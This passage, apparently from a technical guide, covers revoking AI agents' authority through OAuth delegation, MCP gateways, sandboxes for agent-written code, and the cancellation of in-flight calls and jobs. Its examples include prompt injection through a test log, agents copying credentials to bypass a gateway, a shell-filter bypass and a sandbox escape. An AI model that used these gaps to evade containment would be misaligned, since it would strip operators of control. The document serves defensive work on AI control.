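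Other drafts focus on passing authority along a chain. *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026) is meant to preserve the user's intent while limiting what each agent can do. That draft expires on 8 December 2026. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) combines sender-bound tokens, token exchange and refresh-token rotation, and the draft expires on 3 March 2027. An earlier proposal, the *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0*, has already expired.

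*Agent Delegation Chain* (Asor, 2026), a draft that expires on 28 February 2027, proposes that the software accepting a tool call verify every delegation without contacting an authorization server. This would make checks faster and keep them working during an outage. But like AgentCap's signatures, these checks can't show whether a delegation has since been revoked, so the service would still need current records or very short-lived tokens.

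### Keeping the token at the gateway

A membrane gateway avoids much of this because the agent never receives the credentials the gateway uses to call servers. The gateway is the repository server's OAuth client and keeps the access and refresh tokens, while the agent has only its session token and local handles.

In the example, the gateway receives token A at 10:00. At 10:20 the coordinator asks the gateway to delegate the branch, and the gateway adds the row for `h_c5Wn…`. The gateway doesn't exchange token A for another token, so there is no token B. At 10:25 the gateway changes the session's epoch from 7 to 8, and both agents' handles stop working. Token A may remain valid until 11:00, but neither agent has it.

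The gateway should also revoke A and its refresh token at the authorization server. RFC 7009 allows this because the gateway is the client that received the tokens. If the revocation request is slow or fails, the agents still have no access, because the gateway has already stopped forwarding their calls.

MCP requires part of this arrangement. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) describes "token passthrough" as an MCP server accepting a client's token without checking that it was issued for that server, then forwarding it to another service. The July 2026 specification forbids this. Servers must accept only tokens meant for them, and a server that calls another service must use a separate token issued by that service's authorization server. A gateway acts as an MCP server for the agent, so it can't forward the agent's token.

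These rules keep a token from being used at the wrong service, but they don't link the lifetimes of the two tokens. A gateway could follow them and still keep using its service token after the agent's session ended. They also don't prevent an agent from getting its own service token another way. Authorization is optional in MCP, and if the agent's shell can read the environment where a local server gets its credentials, the agent can copy them and bypass the gateway.

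peteski22 (2025), in *MCP's Identity Crisis*, complained that the June 2025 specification forbade passthrough without providing a standard mechanism for upstream authentication. The 2026 text says that a server may act as an OAuth client to the services it calls, which gives gateways a clear model to follow. It doesn't tell an operator whether each session should have its own service token.

For revocation, it is better to give each session its own token, preferably under its own grant. If sessions share a token, the gateway can still stop one by refusing its calls, but it can't revoke the token upstream without interrupting the others. Separate grants may require more approvals from the user. A shared token is reasonable for a read-only service where those approvals would be a nuisance, but a deployment service should probably have a separate grant for each session.

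Some products already keep credentials in a gateway and give clients a substitute token. Obot's *MCP Token Security* describes one such gateway and says that revoking the substitute ends access "immediately" across all MCP servers. This is plausible for new calls through the gateway, but Obot is describing its own design. Keeping credentials in one place also makes the gateway a more attractive target.

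### Copies and exchanges beyond the gateway

The gateway has to send token A to the repository server, and it can't make the server delete its copy. Model Context Protocol warns that attackers can use tokens that a server has cached or logged. If A appears in the repository server's logs, someone who reads them at 10:30 can use A to send requests directly to the server, bypassing the epoch check.

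The harm depends on who copied A. A dishonest repository server gains little by keeping A, since it already controls the repository and other services should reject a token that wasn't issued for them. An outsider who finds A in the logs gains much more. Tying A to a key that the gateway keeps would stop the outsider, and so would revoking A if the server used introspection without caching the results.

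A token exchange further downstream is harder to control. Suppose the repository server needs a separate build service to run the tests. At 10:20 it exchanges A for a one-hour token D that the build service accepts. D never passes through the gateway, which may have no record of it. When the developer cancels at 10:25, the gateway revokes A, but D works for another 55 minutes unless the authorization server extends the revocation to D and the revocation reaches the build service.

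The agents can't use D directly, which is an improvement over giving B to the tester. But the build service can continue work the tester requested, and if the tester was following an attacker's instructions, that work may include the attacker's code. If D appeared in a test log and the gateway failed to remove it, the agents could use it too.

A tool server may also have its own long-term credential for another service. For example, the developer may have connected the deployment server to a cloud account months earlier. The gateway can't revoke that credential through RFC 7009 because it isn't the credential's client. Revoking it would probably also break deployments for everyone else.

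The operator therefore has to find out what each tool server does with tokens before relying on the gateway to revoke access. A server that makes downstream calls should use tokens that last minutes or less and should cancel them when the gateway's token is revoked. In an example from Jones and colleagues, a server exchanges the token it received for one that works at a backend service for one minute. If the repository server had done the same at 10:20, token D would have expired four minutes before the developer cancelled the session.

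## How can code written by an agent run with only the handles it was given?

In the examples so far, an agent makes one tool call at a time, and the gateway receives every handle as a string in a request. Many agents now write a short program that makes dozens of calls in one run. A handle can then be an object in a program variable, and the program may also try to open files or network connections on its own. Whoever runs the program has to supply the objects it needs and withhold everything else. They also need a separate way to stop the program, because revoking its objects leaves it running.

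### Why agents write programs

A model that calls tools one by one has to read each result and copy what it needs into the next call. In an example from Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, an agent downloads the transcript of a sales meeting and attaches it to a customer record. The transcript passes through the model twice, which could add 50,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) for a two-hour meeting. A program can move the transcript between the tools without the model reading it. Anthropic also suggests presenting each tool as a code file, so that the agent loads only the definitions it needs. In its example, this cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000.

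*Code Mode*, by Varda and Pai, describes Cloudflare's version. Cloudflare's software converts an MCP server's tool list into an interface in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript with type annotations. The model then gets a single tool, which runs whatever code the model writes against that interface. Cloudflare opened the service that runs this code to all paying customers in March 2026 (*Dynamic Workers, now in open beta*, 2026), though it has labelled the Codemode library experimental.

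On Anthropic's platform, the model's code runs in a container. When the code calls a tool, it pauses until the developer's software returns a result. Each pause produces an ordinary tool call, so a membrane gateway can translate the handles and check the session's epoch as before.

Turning tools into functions doesn't turn their results into live objects. When the tester's program calls `repo.open_branch`, the function is a live object, but the MCP server still returns the branch as JSON. The program therefore gets the string `h_x7Kq…`, and the gateway still needs its handle table. Anthropic describes a similar substitution for private data. The MCP client replaces email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders before the model can read them, then looks up the real values when the code passes the placeholders to another tool.

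Cloudflare's own interfaces can pass live objects in both directions. *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, by Varda, Pai and Gupta, gives the example of a chat-room interface where a program subscribes to messages by passing in a callback and gets back an object that ends the subscription. A membrane would have to wrap both the callback and the returned object.

### Hardened JavaScript, step by step

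The JavaScript language has no functions for reading files or contacting servers. The browser or server software adds them, under names such as `fetch`. Hardened JavaScript, a restricted form of the language, makes use of this separation. It runs untrusted code in a compartment, an evaluation environment with its own global object, where the code can access only the standard language features and any objects the host chooses to provide, called endowments.

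Suppose the operator wants to run a program written by the tester with access to the repository and nothing else. The host's code is short:

```
lockdown();

const [repo, revoke] = makeMembrane(realRepo);
const box = new Compartment({ repo: harden(repo) });

box.evaluate(agentCode);
```

`lockdown` freezes the built-in objects that all code in a JavaScript program shares, including the one that gives every array its `map` method. Without `lockdown`, any code can replace `map` with its own function, which then receives the contents of every array that other code maps over. If the host ever put `realRepo` in such an array, the tester's program could capture it. `lockdown` also stops code from using the `constructor` property, which every JavaScript function has, to build new functions from text. Those functions would run in the host's global environment, where `fetch` is available.

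The next line creates a membrane around the repository, using the algorithm described earlier. The host keeps `revoke`.

`new Compartment` creates the environment and supplies `repo` as its only endowment. The compartment has its own versions of the functions that run text as code, so any code the program generates also runs inside the compartment. By default it also gets no clock or random numbers, which makes attacks based on precise timing harder.

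`harden` freezes an object and everything reachable through its properties. Without it, the program could replace `repo.openBranch` with its own function, and another compartment that shared the object would call the replacement. Frozen properties are still readable, so if the host supplied `realRepo` itself, the program could read any network client or access token kept in that object's ordinary properties. The membrane's forwarder responds only to method calls, so the program can't read those properties through it.

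The tester's program could look like this:

```
(async () => {
  const copy   = repo;
  const branch = await repo.openBranch("fix-timeout");
  const source = await branch.read("client.js");
  const job    = await branch.startTests();
  // further work
})()
```

While the program is busy with the further work, the developer cancels the session and the host calls `revoke()`.

| What the program tries next | Before revocation | After revocation |
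|---|---|---|
| `repo.openBranch("second")` | Returns a wrapped branch | Fails |
| `copy.openBranch("second")` | Returns a wrapped branch | Fails |
| `branch.commit(changes)` | Commits | Fails |
| `job.logs()` | Returns the logs | Fails |
| `fetch(address)` | Fails, because the compartment has no such function | Fails |
| `source.length` | Works | Works |
| `while (true) {}` | Runs forever | Runs forever |

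The row for `copy` shows why the host can't revoke access by deleting `repo` from the compartment's global object. The program may already have stored the object somewhere else, and only the membrane's flag applies to every copy.

### Stopping the program

The last two rows are beyond any membrane. After revocation the program can still compute, fill memory and work on data it has read. It can also catch the error from a failed call and try again:

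```
while (true) {
  try { await branch.commit(changes); } catch {}
}
```

None of these commits will succeed, but each attempt may send the gateway another request to refuse.

A compartment that shares a thread with its host has a worse problem, because JavaScript runs one piece of code at a time on each thread. While the program is in a loop that never waits, the host can't call `revoke()` or do anything else on that thread. If the repository's methods also finish without waiting, the program could keep committing indefinitely while the developer's cancellation sits in a queue. The program can also use up the memory it shares with the host and crash both.

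The program therefore needs a boundary that something outside it can destroy, such as a separate process, a worker (a second JavaScript thread with its own memory), or an isolate (a separate instance of the JavaScript engine). The host can create a compartment inside any of these. The switch for the membrane belongs outside that boundary, in the parent program or at the gateway, where a loop can't block it.

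Limits set in advance help when nobody notices that a program has gone wrong. Cloudflare's *Custom limits* describes limits on processor time and the number of outgoing requests. In its example, a program gets 10 milliseconds and five requests, and exceeding either limit immediately throws an exception. The request limit would soon end the retry loop above. But a program uses no processor time while it waits, so one that wakes every ten minutes to check whether its handles work again could stay within both limits for a long time. Such a program also needs a limit on elapsed time. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* lists errors for code that exceeds its maximum execution time and for expired containers.

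When a developer cancels a session, the host should revoke the program's handles before terminating it, because termination may take time or fail, and the program could use its handles in the meantime. The host should also discard whatever the program has printed. In Code Mode, the agent receives a script's output when the script finishes, and that output may contain files that the program read but the model has never seen. If the tester's own loop is still running, it could pass them on.

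Files that the program leaves on disk need similar care. Anthropic returns an identifier that lets a developer reuse a container. This is convenient within a session, but a new session should start with a new container because the old one may still hold files from the cancelled work. In its post, Anthropic also encourages agents to save working functions for reuse. The epoch check will reject an old handle string in a saved function, but a function that takes `repo` as an argument will run with the new session's authority. An attacker who influenced the tester could therefore leave a harmful function for its successor, so an operator who revokes the tester for following an attacker's instructions should also delete the functions it saved.

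### How far to trust a compartment

Hardened JavaScript, which Mark Miller helped design, grew out of Secure ECMAScript (SES). The open-source Endo project maintains the `ses` package, which adds `lockdown`, `harden` and `Compartment` to ordinary JavaScript engines. The cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask, for example, uses the package to confine third-party code.

In 2025 the proposal to add compartments to JavaScript was still at Stage 1, which means the standards committee had agreed to examine the problem but hadn't settled on a design. Browsers and Node.js, the most common server software for JavaScript, had no built-in compartments, so programs running on them needed the package to use compartments.

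That dependence has caused at least one serious flaw. An engine can control what code imports as it runs, but the package has to search a program's text for attempts to load outside modules. In 2023 its maintainers fixed a gap in that search. Code in a compartment with no endowments could reach the host's module loader by putting three dots in front of the import. Depending on the host, an attacker could then leak data or run arbitrary code. The membrane would not have stopped this, because the import didn't pass through it.

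Even without such bugs, a compartment offers little protection against attacks like Spectre because it shares memory with its host. These attacks exploit the processor's predictions about what to run next to read memory that a program shouldn't be able to access. Code that may follow an attacker's instructions is best run in a compartment inside a stronger boundary, with the compartment controlling precisely which objects the code receives.

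### Isolates, WebAssembly and containers

| Boundary | Smallest thing it confines | Isolation | How to pass a live handle | How to stop the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compartment | One function or package | Language rules, in shared memory | As an ordinary object | Needs another boundary |
| Isolate | One program | Separate memory within the engine | Through a stub that sends messages | Destroy the isolate |
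| WebAssembly instance | One compiled module | Separate memory, enforced by the runtime | As a number or opaque reference that the host looks up | Interrupt it, if the runtime allows this |
| Container | A group of programs | Separate processes, files and network, but a shared operating-system kernel | As a message, usually containing a string | Kill the container |

Isolates seem the best match for short programs that mostly call tools. Varda and colleagues say that an isolate starts in a few milliseconds, around 100 times faster than a typical container, and uses a few megabytes of memory, 10 to 100 times less than a container. These are Cloudflare's own figures for a service it sells, although it sells containers too. An operator can therefore create a new isolate for every program and throw it away afterwards, which helps with revocation because nothing carries over to the next program.

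Passing handles to an isolate is nearly as easy as passing them to a compartment. The parent program gives the new isolate an environment that contains stubs, objects whose methods send messages back to the parent. Varda and Pai contrast this with the usual arrangement, in which code starts with general network access and uses a key to reach particular services. In Code Mode, `fetch` throws an error, the parent keeps the access tokens, and the generated code can call only the stubs it was given. The two Cloudflare posts don't describe a way to revoke a stub while code is using it. A developer could add one by pointing each stub to a membrane's forwarder in the parent.

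Some programs need ordinary web requests, for example because they use an existing library. Cloudflare lets the parent intercept every request and add credentials to it, change it or refuse it. The parent could refuse them all once the session's epoch changes. Until then, it has to work out what each request would do to decide whether to allow it. Varda and colleagues consider this much harder than writing an interface with only the permitted functions.

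Varda and colleagues concede that security bugs are more common in V8, the JavaScript engine they use to run isolates, than in typical hypervisors, the software that separates virtual machines. Cloudflare therefore adds a second sandbox and says it installs V8's security fixes within hours. Operators who run isolates on their own servers would have to do both themselves.

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format, and a WebAssembly module can call only the outside functions that its host supplies. The host and module usually pass a handle as a number, which the host looks up in a table, much as the gateway looks up `h_x7Kq…`. Agents rarely write WebAssembly directly, so the host may have to run a JavaScript or Python interpreter in WebAssembly, which makes programs slower. The design software company Figma accepted this slowdown in 2019. It had been running plugins in a forerunner of SES,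 but after learning of security holes in that system, it moved them to a JavaScript interpreter compiled to WebAssembly.

Many coding agents need compilers, package managers and a shell, and a container is the practical choice for them. Willison (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*, writes that he no longer uses MCP with coding agents because he finds command-line programs and code libraries more effective. A command-line program works with names and with whatever authority its account has, so it can't accept a live handle. The operator can place the gateway's string handles in the container and block every network route except the one to the gateway, but any code in the container can then use those handles, including any package the agent installs.

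Filtering shell commands is a poor substitute for this boundary. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) cites a fault reported in March 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When an agent joined two commands with `&&`, the program checked only the first against its list of forbidden commands. Even a filter that parses shell commands correctly can fail to stop an agent from opening a forbidden file through Python.

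### A process boundary in Agent libOS

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a working system that combines limited handles with a boundary it can terminate. Its agents can write new tools in TypeScript while they run. The system executes these tools in Deno, a JavaScript and TypeScript runtime, and lets them reach outside it only through a function called `libos.syscall`. The system checks the format of each message sent through this function, then passes it to the same code that handles the built-in tools, which checks the calling agent's capabilities and budget. An agent can therefore write a tool called `deployRelease`, but the tool will fail unless the agent already had permission to deploy.

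The generated code can't import other modules. Before Deno starts, a supervisor takes control of the new process and any processes it starts, so it can end them all together. The system also records processor time, elapsed time, peak memory and the number of `libos.syscall` requests, and counts them against the agent and all its ancestors.

Agent libOS can save an agent's state and later start a copy from it, which creates another way for old authority to return. When it makes the copy, the system compares the saved grants with the current ones and removes any that have since expired or been revoked. A membrane gateway needs the same rule if its sessions can resume from a snapshot, because restoring an old handle table would otherwise restore the old epoch too.

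Zhang ran the system through 33 scripted tasks covering generated tools, copied agents and other features. Agents performed 119 effects, such as writing a file, and none was unauthorized. When a simple wrapper around each tool replaced the system's checks, 20 of 29 effects were unauthorized. When Zhang turned off only the narrowing of authority for copied agents, one effect was unauthorized. The wrapper was a deliberately weak comparison, and the scripts don't search for new ways to escape from Deno. Zhang doesn't claim to prove confinement or to match the strength of an operating-system sandbox, and recommends containers, WebAssembly or small virtual machines where a deployment needs more isolation.

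### Checking the program before it runs

Zhou and colleagues instead reject unsafe programs before they run. In their system, ELBA, the model writes Haskell, a language in which a function's type shows what effects it can have. The developer specifies the type the program must have. For example, a program that must produce a plain integer can't delete files, because calling any function that deletes files would change the program's type. If the model's program doesn't match the required type, ELBA returns the error to the model and asks it to try again.

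Their file-access library works with capabilities. A program can read a file only by presenting a `Path`, an unforgeable value that stands for a directory or file. The host creates the first `Path`, and the program can narrow it:

```
example root = do
    contents <- readRIO (root // "input.txt")
    writeRIO (root // "output.txt") contents
```

Calling `readRIO "/etc/passwd"` fails the type check because a string isn't a `Path`. The type check can't detect when a file inside the permitted directory is a link to one outside, so the `//` operator follows links as the program runs and rejects any result outside the original directory. As with `lockdown`, the method also requires blocking language features that bypass it. Standard Haskell has a few functions that hide effects from the type system, and a restricted version called Safe Haskell excludes them.

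Generated code can start sub-agents, and the type rules also apply to them. A parent can give a sub-agent a stricter type than its own, but not a looser one. The sub-agent's model receives only text, so the parent can't put a `Path` in the instructions. The parent could instead ask the sub-agent for a function that takes a `Path`, then call that function with a narrower `Path` than its own. This would keep the authority out of any text that a model could copy.

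Zhou and colleagues made their test unusually severe by forcing sub-agents to obey any instructions an attacker had planted in their input. They ran 735 attacks against each of four models in a simulated Slack workspace. Between 114 and 310 attacks per model succeeded without a policy, and none succeeded with a policy that tracked where data came from. The policy also blocked some legitimate work, so the number of tasks completed per model fell from between 494 and 558 to between 294 and 351. Because the test used the data-tracking policy rather than the file capabilities, it supports the general method more than it supports `Path`.

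Types are checked before the program runs, so the check can't account for a later revocation. The file library has operations for narrowing a `Path`, reading, writing and listing, but none for revoking. A developer could make `Path` revocable by adding a flag that `readRIO` and the other operations check each time, since a program has no other way to reach a file. The flag wouldn't stop a program that loops forever, and Haskell's types don't show whether a program will finish. Zhou and colleagues leave limits on running time and resources to future work, so an operator would still need to run the generated code in a process that can be killed.

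## What happens to calls and jobs already running when authority is revoked?

Killing the process that runs an agent's code does not stop work the agent has already handed to other machines. When the developer cancels the session, an email may be waiting at the gateway, a deployment may be half finished, and the test job may have most of its 20 minutes left. The guarantees a membrane can make depend on how far each piece of work has progressed.

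| Work at the moment of revocation | What the membrane can guarantee | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Call waiting at the gateway | The call never reaches the tool | Nothing |
| In-flight call, sent on to a tool but not yet returned | The agent never receives the result | Whether the effect happens |
| Effect already committed, such as a new branch | The agent can't use the branch | The branch still exists |
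| Job or schedule that runs without the agent | The agent can't read its output or change it | The job keeps running |

The guarantee for waiting calls holds only if the gateway checks the epoch when a call leaves the queue, because the developer may cancel while the call is waiting. Santos-Grueiro likewise requires any version of PORTICO that queues or batches calls to check each one before its effects occur. Automatic retries need the check too. The membrane can't recall a message once the mail server has accepted it into its own outbox, even if nobody has received it yet.

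### One order for calls and revocations

The forwarding gate described earlier checks the flag and sends the call in a single step, so every call leaves before the revocation or not at all. But the tool acts a little later:

1. At 10:24:59 the gateway checks the epoch, which is still 7, and sends a commit to the repository server.
2. At 10:25:00 the developer cancels, and the gateway changes the epoch to 8.
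3. At 10:25:01 the repository server writes the commit.

Whether the commit was authorized depends on where the system orders events. In the gateway's order, the commit came before the revocation and may stand. In the repository server's order, the revocation came first, so the server should refuse the commit. Either rule can work, but the system needs to order all calls and revocations at one point. Otherwise two copies of a gateway could order the same events differently, and an investigator couldn't tell which effects were authorized.

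*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes both rules. A registry admits each call in a database transaction that also checks whether the authority is current. If the revocation commits first, the registry refuses the call; otherwise the call goes ahead. An operator who wants a later cutoff can have each call carry the version number that the registry checked. A final guard compares that number with the current one immediately before the call takes effect.

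PORTICO's tests handled requests one at a time, so this race couldn't arise in them. Santos-Grueiro states that a concurrent version must either be linearizable, meaning every operation behaves as if it happened at a single instant in one shared order, or recheck the handle immediately before the effect. Otherwise, revocation prevents only new decisions, and effects the monitor has already permitted still go ahead.

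A recheck still leaves a small gap before the write unless the service does both in one step. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) therefore puts the check in the service that commits the effect. In the example, the repository server would store the session's epoch and compare it with the call's epoch in the same transaction that writes the commit. Even then, the physical write can finish just after the authority expires. The paper tested revocation during a pending reservation only at fixed ticks of a logical clock, so it gives little evidence about real timing. An operator can add this commit-time check to its own tools but not to a vendor's server.

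Another option is to delay a call's effect. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of a $50,000 trade on a blockchain, a shared record that grows one block of transactions at a time. The trade can't go ahead until 64 blocks after the agent submits it. The agent's owner revokes its authority at block 5, and the revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final, so the trade fails. A revocation at block 50 would become final around block 70, which may be too late. The delay therefore has to be longer than the time revocation takes, with some margin.

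A gateway could hold each outgoing email for a minute on the same principle. Holding a call like `open_branch` would be a poor choice, because the agent needs the result before it can continue.

### Why Cap'n Proto's revocation can come late

Even inside one program, revocation may not take effect immediately. In the crashes that Reeve reported, calls that started before the revocation kept running and read memory whose contents the server had already destroyed.

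Varda explained the cause in March 2023. Rejecting the `onRevoked` promise only schedules the revocation as an event. The program handles events in turn, so another event may run between the rejection and the revocation. If that event belongs to an agent's call, the call can still have an effect after the rejection. Varda added that the application has no explicit guarantee of when it can assume the revocation has happened.

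Cap'n Proto's library also has `kj::Canceler`, which cancels pending operations synchronously, before the program does anything else. Reeve asked whether the application could trigger the canceler from the revocation promise. Varda replied that this wouldn't solve the problem, because the code attached to the promise would also run as a later event. Varda suggested letting a membrane policy supply a canceler directly.

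A gateway should change the epoch and cancel its own pending operations before it reports that revocation succeeded. This covers only operations inside the gateway, so a server that has already received a call needs a separate request to stop.

### What MCP requires of a server

| | Ordinary call | Task |
|---|---|---|
| How the gateway asks the server to stop | Closes the response stream (HTTP) or sends `notifications/cancelled` (standard input and output) | Sends `tasks/cancel` |
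| What the server must do | Over HTTP, treat the closed stream as a cancellation | Acknowledge the request |
| Must the server stop the work? | No, though it should where it can | No |
| How the gateway learns the outcome | The server should send no response, so the gateway has to find out another way | Asks with `tasks/get` |

Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) lets a server ignore a cancellation if it doesn't recognize the request, has already finished it, or can't cancel it. A deployment server that can't stop a release halfway can therefore finish it and still follow the specification.

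The rule for tasks is looser, because the Model Context Protocol lets the server decide "whether and when" to honor a cancellation. After the server acknowledges the request, the task may stay in the `working` state and still end as `completed`. *Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) explains that in many systems a separate worker decides whether and when to cancel, so the server can't report the outcome when it acknowledges the request.

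After sending a cancellation, a gateway should keep the task ID and ask for the status until the task ends. The protocol allows a client to delete everything it has stored about the task once it sends the cancellation, but a gateway that did this couldn't look the task up again, because the current protocol has no `tasks/list` request. Chang and McCaffrey removed it because many servers can't tell which tasks belong to which caller. If the task has a time limit, `ttlMs`, the server may mark the task as failed or delete its record after the limit passes, but neither action shows that the job has stopped.

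If the gateway closes the stream for `start_tests` just as the repository server creates the task, the job may exist without the gateway ever receiving its ID. For calls that may start jobs, the gateway should therefore keep the stream open until the answer arrives, then cancel the task. It can cancel immediately because a server must not return a task handle until `tasks/get` can find the task.

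Cancellation sometimes fails even on servers that are meant to support it. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues surveyed 55 developers for *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026). Of these, 29% had encountered faults in cancelling operations, and half of that group rated the faults as major. In one bug report the researchers collected, a web crawl kept running in the background after its progress had disappeared from the user interface. Only about 4.6% of the invited developers responded, and the bug reports predate the July 2026 protocol, so the study shows that these faults occur but doesn't give a reliable rate for current servers.

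### Aborting, withholding and compensating

A gateway can abort an in-flight call, let it finish while withholding the result from the agent, or compensate for its effects afterwards.

Aborting works well for reads and computations, which usually leave nothing to repair. Aborting a deployment is riskier. If the server stops after updating five of ten machines, the other five still run the old version. The gateway may have no record of how many machines changed, because a server that acts on the cancellation sends no response.

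To withhold a result, the gateway tells the agent that the session is over but keeps its own connection to the server open. When the call returns, the gateway stores the result for the developer. The deployment then ends in a consistent state, and the gateway has a record of the outcome. But the deployment continues after the developer has asked for everything to stop, which is bad if the release contains an attacker's code.

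Compensation means making another call to reverse the effect of an earlier one. Its standard form is a saga, which splits a long operation into steps and pairs each step with one that undoes it. If the operation fails, the system runs the undoing steps in reverse order. If a session committed code, opened a review and released the new version, the saga would reinstall the old version, close the review and revert the commit.

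*AtomicFaaS* (2026) notes two weaknesses of compensation. Other services can see an effect until the system undoes it, and some effects, such as a sent email, can't be undone. The gateway could send a correction, but the recipient may already have read the first message. Compensation can also remove other people's work, for example by restoring the old version on a machine where a colleague has since installed a newer one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that rolling back one agent's actions may require coordination with what other agents have done.

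The operator should choose the compensating call when configuring the tool, and the gateway should save the compensating call's inputs, such as the previous version number, before the original call goes out. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a language model to find the compensating call and its inputs, because the model may hallucinate either. The risk is greater after a revocation, since the model may have read the attacker's instructions.

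A gateway can avoid some of this by delaying effects until the work is ready. *Cordon* (2026) holds external effects back until it has validated the whole transaction against the user's intent, the agent's authority and policy. If the transaction aborts, those effects never become visible. Once Cordon has released an effect, it can only be audited or compensated for. Holding effects back works well for a release announcement, but, like a fixed delay, it works poorly when the agent needs a call's real result for its next step.

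These methods have had little testing after revocation. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and state, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any rollback mechanism. None of them scored the rollback of tools' effects after the agent's authority had lapsed.

### When nobody knows whether a call succeeded

If the connection breaks during `deploy.release`, the request may never have arrived, the server may have finished and lost the reply, or the release may still be running. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an HTTP error alone doesn't prove that nothing happened.

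The July 2026 revision of MCP makes these cases harder to resolve because a client can no longer resume a broken response stream (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). The client has to send the call again under a new request ID, so the server can't use the ID to recognize the repeat and may deploy twice.

To avoid this duplication, the gateway attaches a unique label, called an idempotency key, to the call and reuses it on every retry. The server stores the key together with the effect, and if it receives the key again, it returns the first result without repeating the work. The server has to store the key itself, because the gateway's record of the request doesn't show whether the server has already acted.

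After a revocation, even a retry with an idempotency key is unsafe. The key prevents a second deployment, but if the first request never arrived, the retry will start a deployment that is no longer authorized. The gateway should instead use a read-only query, such as checking which version each machine is running. One query may not be enough, because a delayed request could still arrive after it. Until the gateway has better evidence, it should list the call as "outcome unknown" rather than "failed".

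### Owners, leases and stop operations

Like the test job, a schedule keeps running without the tester's handles. If the tester has told the repository server to repeat the tests every night at 02:00, the schedule will go on starting a new job each night after the revocation. The gateway needs a record for both the job and the schedule:

```
job:         task 786512e2… on the repository server
owner:       session at epoch 7, tester, through h_c5Wn…
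lease:       2 minutes, renewed by the gateway
to stop:     tasks/cancel, then tasks/get until it ends

schedule:    nightly tests at 02:00 on the repository server
owner:       session at epoch 7, tester, through h_c5Wn…
lease:       2 minutes, renewed by the gateway
to stop:     delete the schedule, then cancel any current run
```

The owner field lets the gateway find everything that the session left running. The gateway should write a provisional record before it sends the call that starts a job. If the gateway crashes before the reply arrives, the record will at least show where to look for the job. If the developer wants the nightly tests to continue, the gateway can explicitly transfer ownership of them to the developer.

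A lease lets a job run for a short time, and the gateway must renew it for the job to continue. The service running the job enforces the lease, so the job ends even if the gateway crashes or the cancellation gets lost. MCP's `ttlMs` value doesn't do this, because it doesn't require the server to stop the work. The drawback of a short lease is that a gateway outage longer than two minutes would end legitimate jobs.

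The stop operation has to disable anything that could restart the work. If the gateway cancels the current test run before deleting the schedule, a new run may start in between. If a server offers neither leases nor a reliable stop operation, the operator could run the tests in its own sandbox, which it can destroy, or refuse to let agents start background jobs on that server.

### Authority for cleanup

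Cancelling the job, deleting the schedule and restoring the old version are tool calls that need authority after the agents have lost theirs. Zhang treats compensation in Agent libOS as a separate operation that needs its own authorization.

A gateway can follow this rule by keeping a cleanup process outside the agents' session. The process should have authority only to stop the recorded jobs and run the compensating calls the operator approved. It shouldn't take instructions from the agents or from tool results, since an attacker who could influence it would regain some of the access the developer just removed. Its authority should expire when the cleanup ends.

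If the gateway revokes its access token for the repository server before cancelling the test job, the server may refuse the cancellation request. The gateway can instead change the epoch, finish the cleanup, and then revoke the token. If the token may have leaked, the gateway should revoke it immediately and use a separate credential for cleanup.

### The exposure window

The exposure window starts when there is a reason to withdraw authority and ends when no work under that authority can cause further effects. It has three parts:

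```
exposure window = detection time + propagation time + stopping time
```

Detection lasts until somebody orders the revocation, and propagation lasts until every copy of the gateway enforces it. Stopping time is how long the slowest remaining work then takes to end.

In the timeline below, the coordinator releases the fix to ten trial machines while the tests run. Each machine takes six seconds to update.

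| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:21:00 | The tester starts the 20-minute test job |
| 10:22:00 | The tester reads an attacker's instructions in the job's log |
| 10:23:00 | The tester schedules nightly tests |
| 10:24:30 | The coordinator calls `deploy.release` |
| 10:24:50 | The coordinator calls `mail.send` to announce the release, and a rate limit holds the call at the gateway until 10:25:10 |
| 10:25:00 | The developer cancels the session, with five machines updated |
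| 10:25:02 | Every copy of the gateway has confirmed the new epoch, and the gateway closes the deployment's stream. The cleanup process deletes the schedule and asks the repository server to cancel the test job |
| 10:25:06 | The deployment server finishes the sixth machine and stops |
| 10:25:10 | The email reaches the front of the queue, and the gateway discards it because its epoch is 7 |
| 10:25:32 | The worker running the tests notices the cancellation and stops |
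| 10:27:00 | The cleanup process has checked all ten machines and restored the old version on six |

The gateway aborted this deployment because the release might have contained the tester's commits. Detection took three minutes, propagation two seconds and stopping 30 seconds, so the exposure window was 3 minutes 32 seconds. The window ends when new effects stop, so it doesn't include the time the cleanup process took to replace the new version on six machines.

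If the repository server had acknowledged the cancellation but not stopped the job, the job would have run until 10:41, a window of 19 minutes. If the job had been on a two-minute lease that the gateway last renewed at 10:24:30, it would have stopped by 10:26:30, a window of four and a half minutes. If the gateway had kept no record of the nightly schedule, the window would have had no fixed end. Faster propagation would have shortened the window by at most two seconds in any of these cases.

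Propagation matters much more when a revocation message fails to arrive. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) tested a network of gateways in which a deliberate fault kept a revocation from reaching four downstream gateways, so they still had the old authority and could change files and databases. In each of 30 test blocks, the system carried out 112 of 225 calls (49.78%), and a second run of 30 blocks gave the same result. With normal delivery, and after recovery from the fault, it carried out none. The network's layout determined these numbers in advance, so they show what one missed delivery can do but not how often deliveries fail.

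Leases can limit this delay too. If each copy of the gateway refuses all calls after ten seconds without fresh confirmation of the epoch, a lost message can extend propagation by only about ten seconds, though a network fault will also block legitimate calls. The gateway should also report the stages of a cancellation separately. In the timeline, it could report to the developer at 10:25:02 that the agents had lost access, but not until 10:25:32 that their work had stopped.

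## What should trigger revocation, and how has it performed in tests?

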